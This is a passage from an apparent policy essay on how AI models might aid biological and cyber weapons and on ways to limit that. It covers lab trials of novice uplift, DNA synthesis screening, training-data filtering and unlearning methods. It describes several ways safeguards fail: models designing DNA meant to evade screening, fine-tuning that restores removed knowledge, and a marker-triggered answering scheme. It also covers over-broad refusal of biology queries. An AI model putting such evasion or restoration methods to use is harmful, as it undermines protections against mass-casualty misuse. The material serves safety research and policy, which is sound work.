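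Later tests focus on troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Two slightly older Anthropic models scored 0.59 and 0.55, so the test no longer distinguishes well between recent models.

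These scores measure how well a model answers questions written by experts. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people working with models on tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts.

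### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research group Active Site tested whether this advantage carries over to a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

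Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. So few people succeeded that the result is weak evidence about whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

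Partial progress was more informative. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one basic task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, about six days earlier than the other group, in which 55.3% succeeded. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests but doesn't establish a modest benefit.

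The trial covered only part of the process of developing a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether such randomised controlled trials (RCTs) overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

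One explanation for the low success rates is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. A manual can explain how to keep a sample sterile, but doing it reliably takes practice. If this explanation is right, a better chatbot will not help novices much, and the difficulty of the physical stages will protect the public even when a model answers every question. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. The participants who had language models also came to see them as less useful as the weeks passed.

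*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, weakens this explanation by analysing the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right components, a purely computational step, before starting the laboratory work. The original trial counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right components, and only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

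But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that, of the 60 people who requested anything, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The second figure may be too high, since people who planned correctly were perhaps also better in the laboratory. Still, about half the group had failed before their manual skill mattered, often after bad advice from a model. The SecureBio and RAND team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

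Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They arrange the skills by how long a novice needs to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
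| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They consider the skills at the bottom a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse needs only those near the top. They argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition. But most of those students had teachers and colleagues, and a lone attacker might not.

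The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But hardly anyone completed the core sequence in eight weeks.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI can supply the expert judgement at the bottom of the table. High scores on troubleshooting questions suggest that models already have some of it. If a novice can get that judgement by conversing with a model, part of the tacit-knowledge barrier is an information stage, and restrictions on models matter more than the emphasis on manual skill implies.

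### What newer models add for experts

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, cover more of the path to a weapon than the laboratory trial did, but the tests they describe involved no physical work. For the June card, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic says the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, though every plan had critical gaps. Uplift was strongest for delivery and dissemination and weakest for acquisition and production.

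This is the most direct recent evidence on how uplift varies by stage, and it fits the idea that AI helps least where the obstacles are physical. But the evidence is limited because the teams rated their own uplift. They may have overrated AI's help with dissemination plans, since they will never find out whether those plans work.

For the September card, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Experts have not yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. According to Anthropic, the model presented over-optimistic plans and made errors that knowledgeable users caught but others carried forward. The model may therefore help users more if they have more expertise. OpenAI's 2024 results showed the same pattern, although only its experts used a version of GPT-4 that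 did not refuse.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons risks. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher.

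The judgement about the higher threshold depends on very few people. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of those three compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0, so one more rating could change the overall result. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting new kinds of trial for expert uplift now, because these will be much harder to design than trials with novices.

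The table shows how far these studies cover OpenAI's five stages.

| Stage | Tests on paper or computer | Hands-on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Yes | Little physical work involved |
| Acquisition | Yes | In part: making a harmless virus with supplied materials |
| Magnification | Yes | No |
| Formulation | Yes | No |
| Release | Yes | No |

The table will probably stay empty for release, since a realistic test would be dangerous or illegal. Researchers could study acquisition further, for instance by testing whether a model helps people set up a laboratory or find suppliers. The published studies also leave out the links between stages, where a person who can do each task separately may still fail.

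### Screening DNA orders

Some restrictions on physical stages operate outside the AI model. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In DNA synthesis screening, a company compares each order with sequences from dangerous agents, and may check who the customer is, before making or shipping anything. This check works at the acquisition stage. Unlike a restriction inside one developer's model, it applies equally to customers who used a well-guarded model, an open-weight model with no safeguards, or no AI at all.

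DNA screening covers only orders placed with companies that screen, and it works best on sequences that resemble known threats. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about weapons. She argues that the cases expose gaps in DNA screening, AI safety rules and US federal rules for risky research. Anthropic blocked all five voluntarily, and she sees no law that would have required it to.

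AI may also weaken DNA suppliers' screening. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA that would get through screening and still form a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten targets. Every model tested got full marks on the criteria for evading screening and for being manufacturable, but did less well on whether the product would work. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect biological reality. If the results are even roughly right, though, screening and model safeguards are not independent protections, because a person who gets unrestricted help from a model may also have a better chance of getting past screening.

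### Physical checkpoints and shared knowledge

A software attack has few natural pauses. Kimi K3 completed the UK and US institutes' simulated network attack without having to deal with a supplier or build anything physical. After analyzing a flaw, a model can start on the exploit a second later, on the same computer.

A person with a finished biological design still has to order materials, gain access to a laboratory and spend weeks on work that may fail. Suppliers, colleagues or the police may notice at any of these steps. This makes biological stages easier to separate than digital ones, because society can guard acquisition and production directly while a developer concentrates on the stages where its model would help most. In terms of the earlier three-stage calculation, AI seems to raise the chance of success only slightly at the physical stages, so withholding its help there would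 achieve little. Withholding help with planning a release might achieve more, if the June teams' ratings are a fair guide, and few medical researchers would miss that help.

The protection depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which others have to deter instead. A state can have its own laboratories and specialists, so it may never have to pass a supplier's check. Technology could also remove some of the pauses. In 2024, OpenAI raised the possibility that a model with access to a cloud laboratory, where customers run experiments remotely, could carry out some of the steps itself.

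Beneficial and harmful uses of AI in biology may be hard to separate, starting at the design stage. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Both uses also require some of the same laboratory skills, which is why Active Site could study how people make viruses by using a virus that doctors use to treat patients.

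Anthropic's tests of beneficial uses show how much a developer would give up by restricting design. For the June card, biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In September's version, with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The ability to stand in for a missing specialist on a defensive project is close to the ability that Anthropic's higher threshold describes, and differs mostly in what the team wants to make.

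When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and accepted a large loss of legitimate use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that this was deliberate, partly because sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company separately offered vetted scientists wider access. Anthropic restricted the whole subject even though biology has physical checkpoints that software lacks.

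The two arguments are compatible because checkpoints separate one stage from the next but don't separate a vaccine designer from a weapon designer within the same stage. Restricting help with late stages, such as release, looks feasible and would hinder medicine little, but a capable attacker would still have all the design help. Restricting design help would hinder that attacker earlier, but it would also hinder everyone else much more. A developer who filters biology out of a model's training data has to make the same choice for each document.

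## Leaving one stage out of the training data

Data filtering acts earlier than any other restriction on a model. It appeals most to developers of open-weight models because someone who runs a downloaded copy can supply the missing knowledge only by teaching it to the model or looking it up, unless the model can work it out from the rest of its training data.

### How a filter works

The developer starts by defining what to remove. "Anything about breaking into computers" defines a subject, while "working exploits" defines a stage.

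The developer next looks for documents that cover the stage to be left out. The training data contains far more documents than people could read, so the developer can first run a check that takes little compute, such as a keyword search, on all of them and then pass the suspicious ones to a classifier trained on labelled examples. The developer then deletes the flagged documents, or only the passages about that stage, and trains the model on what remains.

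The last step is to compare the filtered model with one trained the same way on the unfiltered data. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the filter caused a low exploit score or the model would have scored low anyway. Comparing small models, or repeating only the last phases of training, costs less than training a large model twice.

A developer can filter some training phases and not others. In pretraining, the model learns from a large, general collection of text and code. Mid-training continues with a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Reinforcement learning uses tasks, so the developer filters it by removing tasks instead of documents. Tasks may be easier to sort by stage than documents because each has an explicit goal. For example, a task that rewards running code on a target trains exploitation, and one that rewards a working patch trains repair.

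### Documents that serve several stages

Text rarely covers only one stage. After a program's maintainers fix a flaw, the researcher who found it may publish an article that explains the cause, includes an input that triggers the flaw, shows how to turn the flaw into an exploit, and describes the repair. Deleting the article from the training data removes all four parts. Deleting only the exploit keeps more of the benefit, but an attacker can also use what remains. In ExploitBench, for example, models could reach the faulty code mostly by reading the official fix.

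Sorting the documents is also difficult. The experts who graded proofs of concept for *CyberDualEval* on a four-level scale agreed only about half the time, and a classifier trained on such labels will also learn their inconsistencies.

Suppose a filter is meant to remove exploits from a collection of a million documents. It deletes 90% of the exploits, but it also deletes 30% of the flaw analyses and repairs because they look similar. It wrongly deletes only one in a thousand of the other documents.

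| Documents | In the collection | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Flaw analyses and repairs | 30,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Everything else | 960,000 | 960 | 959,040 |

The filter sorts 98.9% of the documents correctly, but almost half of what it deletes is material that defenders want, and a thousand exploits remain in the training data. A stricter setting would catch more of those exploits but also delete more of the analyses. A filter for a whole subject avoids this particular problem because it doesn't have to separate the documents in the first two rows.

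### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a very large model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. The model steadily improved at finding and exploiting flaws as that training increased. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but somebody did include those security tasks, so the skill was not purely a by-product of learning to program.

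Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security data from both phases and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

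| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is valuable because developers seldom publish one for a model of this size. The filter had a small effect. K3.1 Pro had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. If exploitation is one step in an attack and nothing else changes, this reduces the chance that the whole attack succeeds by roughly a tenth.

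Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a reduction of about a fifth. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough.

Moonshot aimed to limit the skill rather than remove it altogether. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard allows open models to become more dangerous each year, as long as closed models stay ahead of them.

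### Why the exploit score fell so little

A drop of 9.5 points fits better with Carlini and colleagues' view that exploit skill follows from general improvements than with the idea that it depends on specific examples, though Moonshot's experiment is not a clean test.

The published accounts mention removal from mid-training and reinforcement learning, but not from pretraining. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so it had probably learned about exploits from ordinary public code and articles. Additional programming training might have made that knowledge much more useful. The filter may also have missed relevant documents. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have to filter the pretraining data too and retrain the model from scratch.

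It is also unclear whether Moonshot tried to remove a stage or a subject. Maier writes of "security-related data", AsiaOne of "cyber-related data" and Constantin of material related to cyberattacks. Removing security-related data would remove lessons on finding and repairing flaws, while removing only material about attacks might leave those lessons in. The first two descriptions suggest that Moonshot targeted a whole subject, though it then tested the model at a single stage. China's draft export controls, published a week before the model, distinguish between stages. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

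### The abilities that K3.1 Pro kept

K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis also found large gains over K3, as Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

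| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing flaws) | 41% | 64% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

The rise in the Cyber Index is the most relevant because Artificial Analysis (2026) designed it to measure how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. A model can evidently become much better at defensive work even when its developer removes security data from the later phases of training.

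These scores don't measure collateral damage, though. They compare K3.1 Pro with an older model that had much less training, and the extra training could easily hide a loss for defenders. K3.1 Pro's 64% on the Cyber Index would be an 11-point drop if the unfiltered version would have scored 75%, but no drop if it would also have scored 64%. Accounts of the launch give the unfiltered version's score only for the exploit test. K3.1 Pro's weaker results are just as hard to interpret. It scored 38.1% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%, but nothing links that gap to the filter.

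A comparison with DeepSeek's model gives weak evidence that the filter damaged exploit writing more than finding and fixing. K3.1 Pro beat a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash by 64% to 57% on the Cyber Index, but lost to V4.1-Flash by 81.0% to 85.7% on Moonshot's exploit test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have won the exploit test with 90.5%. The evidence is weak because different organisations ran the two tests, the exploit scores are close, and the two DeepSeek versions may not be identical.

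Moonshot released the weights as promised, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The same day, 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) reported that the model had come first among open-weight models in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out. The ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions, but these involved general work. By early December, no outside group appeared to have published an exploit test of K3.1 Pro like the one the UK and US institutes ran on K3.

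Outsiders can test how well the released model writes exploits, but they would need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison between the two. They could also measure how much further training would restore the lost skill. For an open-weight model, that matters more than the score at release, and Moonshot's published figures don't cover it. The model's size gives some protection against casual tampering, because its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format, or 1.4 terabytes heavily compressed, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. A well-funded group could still rent the hardware.

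### Did Kimi K3 learn from filtered outputs?

The training data for the earlier Kimi K3 may have been filtered without its developer, Moonshot, planning it. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on its outputs, but the accusation is unproven. The Decoder suggests that K3 had few exploits to learn from because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack work.

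This is a hypothesis. The Decoder sees support for it in the UK and US institutes' results. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that a company copying public outputs could hardly have seen. But the same results would appear if K3 were a weaker or less reliable model. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from K3's training data, or from an experiment that distils one model twice, once with its classifiers on and once with them off.

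If the hypothesis is right, the classifiers filtered one stage out of K3's training data. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that such a gap doesn't last. Three months later, with the same base and without the security data in its later training, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. Moonshot had supplied most of what K3 lacked through more training on other things.

### Deep Ignorance and biological knowledge

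Biology offers a better test of filtering from the start of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. These are much smaller than K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but their small size let the researchers train filtered and unfiltered versions and compare them properly.

O'Brien and colleagues first checked every document against a list of terms associated with biological threats. Documents containing these terms went to a classifier, which assessed whether the content was hazardous. Because the slower classifier ran on only a small share of the collection, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the term list flagged. The researchers also had a language model rewrite dense scientific papers as lectures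 and multiple-choice exams. Such variety can keep a classifier from mistaking the style of a journal article for dangerous content.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with proxy questions that do not ask for a weapon. Models can guess some answers from the wording alone, so the researchers also prepared versions without such shortcuts. The filtered models scored close to chance. The researchers observed no loss on standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

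The filter also remained effective under further training. People will try to teach an open-weight model the missing material, and safeguards added after training often fail within a few dozen steps of such teaching. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of training on text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after training.

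These results are much stronger than Moonshot's, probably for several reasons. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start, whereas K3.1 Pro was built on a model that could already write exploits. The two projects also measured different things. Many biological questions require specific facts, and a model is unlikely to deduce a fact it was never trained on. Writing an exploit is mainly a skill, and a model can learn much of it by debugging ordinary programs. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small, so the results may not hold for larger models, which may be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

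The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can fetch such information itself. Filtering therefore makes a model a poor source of hazardous facts but does not stop it from reading, explaining and applying a document that somebody finds. This limit is important in practice because, as OpenAI found in 2024, much of this information is available online. It matters less for knowledge that few people have written down, such as how to diagnose an unusual laboratory failure, because there may be no document to supply.

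*Deep Ignorance* filtered out content related to biological threats, whichever step of making a weapon it concerned, and did not try to keep design while removing formulation or release. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that filtered only the late stages out of a language model's training data. Such a filter would probably be weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance* against a user who supplies the missing information in a document, because the model would keep all the surrounding biology and understand the document better.

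### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a biological design tool from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. It learns from DNA sequences instead of text, predicting the next letter of a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word, and it can write new sequences. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. For safety reasons, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

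Unwanted material was much easier to define and detect in genomic data than in text, because public databases record which organism a genome comes from. The developers could therefore exclude a whole category by its label. The exclusion worked at first. Evo 2 predicted the excluded sequences poorly, and its estimates of how mutations would affect the viruses' proteins were close to random.

Later studies found that the protection was incomplete. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that further training made Evo 2 better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. On one task relevant to misuse, the retrained model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This ability is too slight to make the model a reliable designer of anything dangerous. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei and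 colleagues, 2025) found that further training could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. The original model already contained some of the relevant information, even though its ordinary predictions did not reveal it.

One likely reason is that the excluded genomes have much in common with the rest. Viruses depend on the cells they infect to read their genes, so viral and cellular DNA follow many of the same rules, and a model trained on cellular DNA has already learned those rules. Filtering out genomes by their origin therefore doesn't remove everything the training data reveals about them.

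Evo 2's developers also removed a subject from the training data, but a narrower one than *Deep Ignorance* removed. The model mainly supports the design stage, and the exclusion removed its design help with one group of viruses for every user. Researchers who study viral diseases, or who adapt harmless viruses to carry gene therapies, lost the same help as someone planning a weapon.

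## Unlearning one stage after training

Unlike filtering, unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer can first test what the model can do and then try to remove the dangerous part. Unlearning also costs far less than training a second model on different data.

### Two opposed aims

An unlearning method trains the model a little further, to make it worse on the forget set while leaving its behaviour on the retain set unchanged. The method combines both aims in a single number, the loss, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller:

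L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters. L_forget is large while the model still performs well on the forget set, and L_retain is large when its behaviour on the retain set has drifted from the original. The developer chooses the weight α. A small α gives thorough forgetting but does a lot of damage to other capabilities, while a large α protects the retain set but may barely reduce performance on the forget set.

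To restrict exploit writing alone, a developer would put exploits in the forget set and put analyses and repairs of the same flaws in the retain set. The loss protects only what the retain set represents, so if that set contains no security material, the method could remove flaw analysis along with exploit writing.

### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Both are old by the field's standards, but researchers still compare new methods with them.

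A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which the later layers work from. RMU spoils the activations of hazardous text at one layer so that later layers can't use them. It picks a random direction u at the start and keeps it fixed. Its two losses are:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

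In these formulas, h_new is a token's activations in the model under training, h_old is its activations in a frozen copy of the original, and c sets how far to push the activations. The squared double bars mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (1, 2) has a squared distance of 5² + 6² = 61 from the target, and training reduces this by moving the token toward (6, 8), regardless of what it meant. A harmless token that drifts from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2) adds 0.25 to L_retain, which α = 100 scales to 25 in the total loss. Keeping both terms low therefore requires parameter changes that move the hazardous token far and the harmless one hardly at all. No such change exists if the two tokens are entangled, meaning that the layers RMU changes receive nearly the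 same numbers for both.

The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about precursors to the hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, instead of the knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The table shows RMU's results on three models, including their scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to check for side effects.

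| Model | Biology, before and after | Cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. Each lowered the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points and still left the cyber score at 35% or more.

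RMU's results look worse when broken down by subject. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. Vaccine researchers and network defenders need knowledge of those two subjects. Li and colleagues expected some harm to defenders and suggested giving approved professionals the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

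"The WMDP Benchmark" traces the damage to the retain set of general Wikipedia articles. It also describes retain sets about biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge being removed. Unlearning a single stage will probably be harder, because analyses of a flaw resemble exploits for that flaw even more closely than those retain sets resembled the forget set.

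### Why a WMDP score describes a subject

Li and colleagues wrote cyber questions for four stages: reconnaissance, "weaponization & vulnerability discovery", exploitation and post-exploitation. They concentrated on the second, which combines finding a flaw with writing the exploit. The usual cyber score averages all four stages. The biology questions also run from ideation to release and produce one score.

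An average like this can make a precise method look like a failure. Suppose a test has 50 questions on finding flaws and 50 on exploiting them, and a model gets 60% of each right. A perfect single-stage restriction would lower the score on the exploit questions to 25% and leave the other at 60%, so the total would be 42.5%. A method that destroyed all security knowledge would lower the total to 25%. A developer who chose the method with the lower total would wrongly pick the one that also removed the model's ability to find flaws.

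The test's format is another limitation. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into an attack. They consider a low score better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. This is reasonable for biological facts but less so for exploit writing, because a good programmer who forgets the names of attack tools can still work out an exploit by trial and error.

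Some WMDP questions aren't hazardous. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, report that human raters checked 128 of the cyber questions and judged 20 not dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. If that sample is typical, a model that has lost only dangerous knowledge should score above the 25% expected from guessing. Easley and Farquhar's model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and still got 58% of the other 20 right, it would score 30%. If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%. A much lower score would mean it had lost harmless knowledge too.

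Easley and Farquhar's own unlearning method trains the model to represent a request for unwanted knowledge much as it represents an ordinary request. It ended at 37%, and RMU ended at about 34%. Both figures are in the acceptable range, but the model trained with RMU often gave answers containing strings of nonsense. Easley and Farquhar say their method may leave the knowledge in the model but make it impossible to express.

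Researchers still use WMDP in the old way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports that a new method beats RMU on the benchmark's biology and cyber questions and scores slightly higher on MMLU. The method's retain set is still Wikipedia text.

### Pairing harmful and harmless uses of a concept

The forget and retain sets must cover the same topics to test whether a model keeps harmless knowledge of a subject. For *ConceptGuard* (August 2026), Kale and Harris built 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts. Each pair contains a harmful and a benign use of one concept. Cybersecurity has the most pairs, with 302.

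They first trained each model on both halves of the pairs, then applied an unlearning method to the harmful half, using the benign half as the retain set. Another AI model scored the answers for harm and helpfulness, and the difference between the two scores is the model's "separation". The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
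| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse the harmful half | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the harmful text. Of the four unlearning methods, it removed the most harm, but it also removed most of the helpfulness. SimNPO and UNDIAL make harmful answers less likely in gentler ways. RMU had the best separation on three of the four models tested, but on Llama it reached only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful half, which is in effect a filtered model. Leaving the material out therefore worked much better here than removing it afterwards.

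RMU's separation improved from 0.26 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.53 on a 32-billion-parameter one, so the gap may be smaller in large models. Results for particular concepts did not carry over between models, so a developer would have to test each concept again on each new model. For example, three of the four methods separated automation well on the small Qwen model, but all four separated it badly on Llama.

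Training the model to refuse also gave better separation than any unlearning method, but this measures only the model's behavior, and the ability may remain. The benchmark is probably easier than the real task. Kale and Harris had just taught the models the harmful material from one compact dataset, whereas knowledge from pretraining comes from millions of scattered documents. Different AI models wrote the harmful and benign texts, so a method could separate them partly by style. The concepts also exclude catastrophic uses such as bioterrorism.

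ConceptGuard's pairs differ by intent rather than by stage. Intent doesn't determine the stage, since a tester may write exploits and a thief may look for flaws. A model could therefore separate harmful from benign requests perfectly and still write exploits for anyone who gave a defensive reason.

### Marking hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it

Refusal training usually spreads too far, and the model starts to decline ordinary questions near the forbidden ones. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, blame this on ignorance. They argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, published in July, therefore teaches the hazardous material under a label:

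1. Software scores each sentence in WMDP's biology forget set by how hazardous its meaning appears, and puts a special marker before the high scorers. The model trains further on the marked text.
2. The model then practises the same hazardous questions in two forms. With the marker present it gives the answer, and without the marker it refuses. Harmless questions are part of the mix.
3. Once the model is in use, the developer's system never inserts the marker, so the model refuses.

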